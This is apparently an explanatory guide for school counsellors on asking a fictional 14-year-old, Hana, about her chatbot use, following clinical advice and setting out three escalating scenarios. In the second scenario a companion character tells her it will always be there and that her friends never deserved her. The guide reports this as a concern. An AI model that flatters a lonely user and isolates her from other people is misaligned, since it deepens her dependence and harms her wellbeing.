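In a 2026 JAMA Psychiatry paper, Shaddy Saba of New York University and William Weeks argued that therapists should ask patients about AI as they do about diet, exercise and alcohol. They suggest first mentioning that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking whether the patient has tried it. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026), Saba says that patients who feel judged are "just not going to want to work with us". Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, adds that people often tell chatbots things they can't tell others for fear of judgement, and that these may include suicidal thoughts.

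The American Psychological Association's article adapts the paper into four steps, according to Sentio, an American organisation that trains therapists and whose research the article cites. The therapist asks every patient about AI use in a way that makes the question sound normal, finds out what the AI does for the patient, explores worries with the patient's permission, and keeps the subject open in later sessions. Sentio's research found that most patients don't bring up their AI use unprompted. Some are ashamed, but more often they don't realise it is relevant. The same is probably true of students, who have little reason to think a counsellor would care what they type to an AI.

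In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, recommends asking about five things: the amount and timing of use, what the person talks about, what they get from it, what it is replacing, and which chatbot it is. His team sent more than 100 mental health clinicians an invented case about a man who had stopped going to a support group that was helping him and was spending several hours a night with a chatbot that, in his words, understood him "better than anyone". Most clinicians responded with interest, but many didn't ask how much he used it or in what pattern.

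Torous also describes how the same chatbot can affect people differently. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeatedly ask it for reassurance, which brings brief relief but strengthens the cycle. Someone with depression may go over the same painful thoughts with a chatbot that never changes the subject. A school counsellor shouldn't diagnose either condition, but telling a school psychologist "she asks it the same question 20 times a night" is much more useful than saying "she uses it a lot".

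This advice has limits in a school. Torous's questions came from discussions among clinicians, not from a trial comparing them with other questions. The JAMA Psychiatry paper is about patients who have come for therapy, while a student may have been called out of class without knowing why. Saba would like patients to bring more and more of their chatbot conversations to therapy. These may be a "treasure trove of information" for a therapist, as he puts it, but parents may be entitled to read any that a school keeps on file. A counsellor needs enough detail to judge whether the student is safe and what she needs, and can usually get it by asking her to describe the chats.

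### Starting a conversation with Hana

Hana is a fictional 14-year-old. Since September she has left the school orchestra, her marks in history and science have slipped, and she has twice fallen asleep in the first lesson. Her science teacher heard her turn down a party because she would "rather talk to Chat".

Hana shows at least four of Pennsylvania's five signs, but "Chat" could mean a chatbot or a group of friends, and she may have had good reason to avoid the party. The teacher doesn't need to find out. He can say, "You've seemed tired lately. How are things?", listen to her answer, and tell the counsellor or, in England, the designated safeguarding lead, what he saw and what Hana said, in her own words.

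The counsellor sees her alone, at a time when leaving class won't attract attention, and begins with the limits of confidentiality: "You're not in trouble, and this isn't about homework. Most of what you tell me stays with me. If I thought you or someone else could get badly hurt, I'd have to tell someone who can help, and I'd talk to you about it first." A teacher in England can't promise to keep most of it private, because every concern goes to the safeguarding lead. It would be more honest to say, "I may need to share this with Ms Khan, who looks after safety here."

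It is better to ask first about the change people noticed than about AI. "I hear you've left the orchestra. What happened?" lets Hana give her own explanation. If the counsellor opens with "I'm worried about your chatbot use", Hana learns which answer the adult expects and may agree just to get back to class.

### Asking about the chatbot

After that, the counsellor can bring up AI as something ordinary. Saba's phrase "emotional support" suits adults, but a student who asks ChatGPT about her friends may not think of it that way. The counsellor can instead say, "Lots of people here use ChatGPT or character apps, for homework and for other things. What do you use?" If the student names an app, she will answer "What did you last use it for?" more accurately than "How much do you use it?", which sounds like the start of a telling-off. The counsellor can then ask what time she put the phone down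 last night.

Next, staff can find out what the pupil tells the AI. "What sort of thing do you end up talking about?" lets her mention anything from a recipe to a row with her father. "Is there anything you keep going back to?" may bring out the repeated worry that Torous describes.

The counsellor can then ask about the AI's replies, with questions such as "What does it say when you tell it that?" and "Does it ever disagree with you?" A student who has to think hard about the second question learns something about sycophancy without a lecture. Sentio quotes a useful follow-up from the association's article, which asks whether any responses were less helpful or made the person feel worse. Open questions should come first. "What does it say about your friends?" is better than "Did it tell you to drop your friends?", because a tired or eager student may say yes to the second. Once the student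 has answered in her own words, the counsellor can fairly ask whether the AI ever told her to keep something secret.

The question "Who else knows about this?" often matters more than how many hours a student spends with a chatbot. A student who has also told her sister what she told the chatbot is in a different position from one who has told nobody else. If nobody else knows, the counsellor can ask who would be easiest to tell.

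The last of these questions is about stopping, and it starts with a reassurance: "I'm not going to take it away. But say the app went down for a week. What would that be like?" She might shrug, get annoyed or panic, and the signs of dependence described earlier help to interpret her reaction. Asking what she would miss is just as useful, because her answer shows what someone else might need to provide.

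Hana has seemed tired and withdrawn, so a counsellor trained to ask about suicide should also do that, whatever she has said about AI: "Sometimes when people feel this low, they think about not wanting to be alive. Has that happened to you?" If she says yes, the remaining questions about the chatbot can wait until after the suicide risk assessment.

If Hana mentions that someone has hurt her, the counsellor says "Tell me what happened", lets her finish, and asks nothing more once there is enough to report. Detailed questioning is a job for the authorities, and repeated interviews by school staff can muddle a child's account. If Hana doesn't want to talk, the counsellor can accept that without reproach and offer a definite time: "That's fine. I'm here on Thursday at lunch." Someone should check on her again that week because she still looks exhausted, though her silence is not evidence of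 a problem with AI.

### If the chatbot is no concern

Suppose Hana says that she left the orchestra because her mother's shifts changed and she now collects her two little brothers and puts them to bed. She uses ChatGPT for science, and once asked it how to tell the conductor she was leaving. Her best friend knows all this. A week without ChatGPT would be "annoying before the chemistry test". She says she hasn't had suicidal thoughts. The party was on a night when her mother was working, and she joked about Chat because it was easier than explaining.

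The counsellor can drop the subject of AI, but Hana still needs support. Looking after two children every evening explains the changes in her sleep, orchestra and marks. Schools in England are now expected to identify young carers early, under a section of their statutory guidance. The counsellor might arrange extra time for homework and ask Hana how she would like to raise the subject with her mother. The call home is about Hana's evenings and doesn't need to mention ChatGPT.

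The record can be two lines long, giving the date, the reason for the meeting, what Hana said about her evenings, and what the school will change. It has no reason to include what she uses AI for. If she is interested, the counsellor can tell her that many AI companies use conversations, even sensitive ones, to train their models, and say no more about it. The science teacher can report in a month whether she is still falling asleep.

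### If she needs follow-up

In a second version, Hana's friends stopped speaking to her in June. She found a character app in July and now talks to one character most nights until about one in the morning. It tells her that it will always be there and that her old friends never deserved her. Nobody else knows. She goes quiet at the idea of a week without it, then says, "I'd have no one." She says clearly that she hasn't thought about suicide and that she is safe at home.

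The friends left before she started using the app, so removing it would bring back the June problem without solving it. The counsellor should find out whether the group is bullying her and, if so, deal with that under the school's policy. The app may also be making things worse, because she is losing sleep to it and it tells her that the friendships weren't worth having. The counsellor can help without first deciding how much the group and the app each contribute.

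Hana should have a second appointment within a week, booked before she leaves the room. Until then, one small change is more realistic than quitting. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American Psychological Association similarly advised patients to limit chatbot use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact. Hana could leave her phone in the kitchen at eleven and have lunch in the music room, where she still knows people. Sentio reports that the association's article also recommends that therapists coach patients to write prompts that challenge unhelpful thinking. A counsellor might suggest that Hana ask, "How would my friend describe what happened?" But this makes sense only with a product that a 14-year-old is allowed to use, and the counsellor shouldn't help her use a companion meant for adults.

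Parents should usually know. The 2026 English guidance puts more weight on involving them when a child is distressed, while balancing this against the child's safety, and an American counsellor must also consider parents' rights. Hana can choose whether to tell her mother herself, with the counsellor there, or have the counsellor call first. The counsellor might say: "Hana has been very lonely since the summer, and she's been talking to an app at night instead of sleeping. She's agreed that I can tell you. Please don't take the phone away tonight. Can we plan that together?" The mother doesn't need to hear what Hana told the character, unless it bears on her safety.

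The note should contain facts and Hana's own words, for example: "Talks to a character app most nights until about 1 a.m. Friends stopped speaking to her in June. Says she would 'have no one' without it. Asked directly about suicide and said no. Will tell her mother with me on Thursday." It shouldn't say that she is addicted, since nobody qualified has assessed her. Under the English rules on sharing information, staff should keep what they share relevant and proportionate. If a pupil confides that she is questioning her gender but doesn't ask the school to change anything, staff have no reason under those rules to pass this on unless there is a related safeguarding risk. The same principle is a good one for anything else private that comes up in a chat.

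If Hana's mood or sleep hasn't improved after a few weeks, or gets worse sooner, the counsellor can ask the school psychologist for advice and help the family see a doctor or a mental health service. If Hana agrees, the referral should mention the app, because Sewell Setzer's therapist didn't know he used Character.AI, and Sentio's research suggests that Hana wouldn't bring it up herself. Waiting lists are long in many places, and some respondents to the English consultation complained that schools were taking on mental health work with no specialist services to refer pupils to. The counsellor should therefore keep seeing Hana until someone else has seen her.

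### If she is in immediate danger

In a third version, when asked about suicide, Hana says she has told the character that she doesn't want to be alive and when she is going to kill herself. The response would be equally urgent if she said that somebody at home was hurting her, that she planned to hurt somebody else, or that the "character" had asked to meet her, which may mean a person is behind the account.

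From that moment an adult stays with Hana. The counsellor can say, "Thank you for telling me. I'm not leaving you on your own with this, and here's what happens next." Someone else fetches the person who does suicide risk assessments and the principal (in England, the safeguarding lead). English schools now need reliable cover for when the lead is away, and the department suggests a confidential shared mailbox. A mailbox suits a concern that can wait for an hour, but for this one staff need a phone number that somebody answers. If she has already hurt herself or the danger can't wait, they call the emergency services first.

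The suicide risk assessment matters much more than the chatbot at this point, and nobody should delay it to get into a phone or contact the company. Even if the chatbot character's replies seem to show that the student was only playing a role, she should still be assessed, because teenagers can put real intentions into a story.

The school tells her parents the same day, by phone or in person, and one of them collects her so that she doesn't take the bus home. They need to know what she said, what the assessor recommends, what to keep out of reach at home and who will call in the morning. They also need to know about the app, and to agree with Hana and the assessor how to limit it, so that she doesn't suddenly lose access to it while she is alone that night.

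If the danger is at home, staff contact the child protection authorities before they contact the parents, and ask the authorities who should tell the family and when. In the United States, the adult who heard the disclosure may have to report it personally, even after telling the principal. If staff hear that someone is trying to meet Hana, they should tell the police and leave the account alone so that officers can see it.

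The record has to be fuller than in the other two versions, and the counsellor should write it that day, while the times are fresh in memory. It should cover what Hana said, who assessed her and what they concluded, who called whom and when, and who took her home. If she moves to another school, the English guidance makes the new school responsible for assessing the risk and preparing a safety and support plan, and the two safeguarding leads are expected to speak to each other. The counsellor also arranges to see Hana before lessons on her first morning back, and asks whether she has been talking to the character since.
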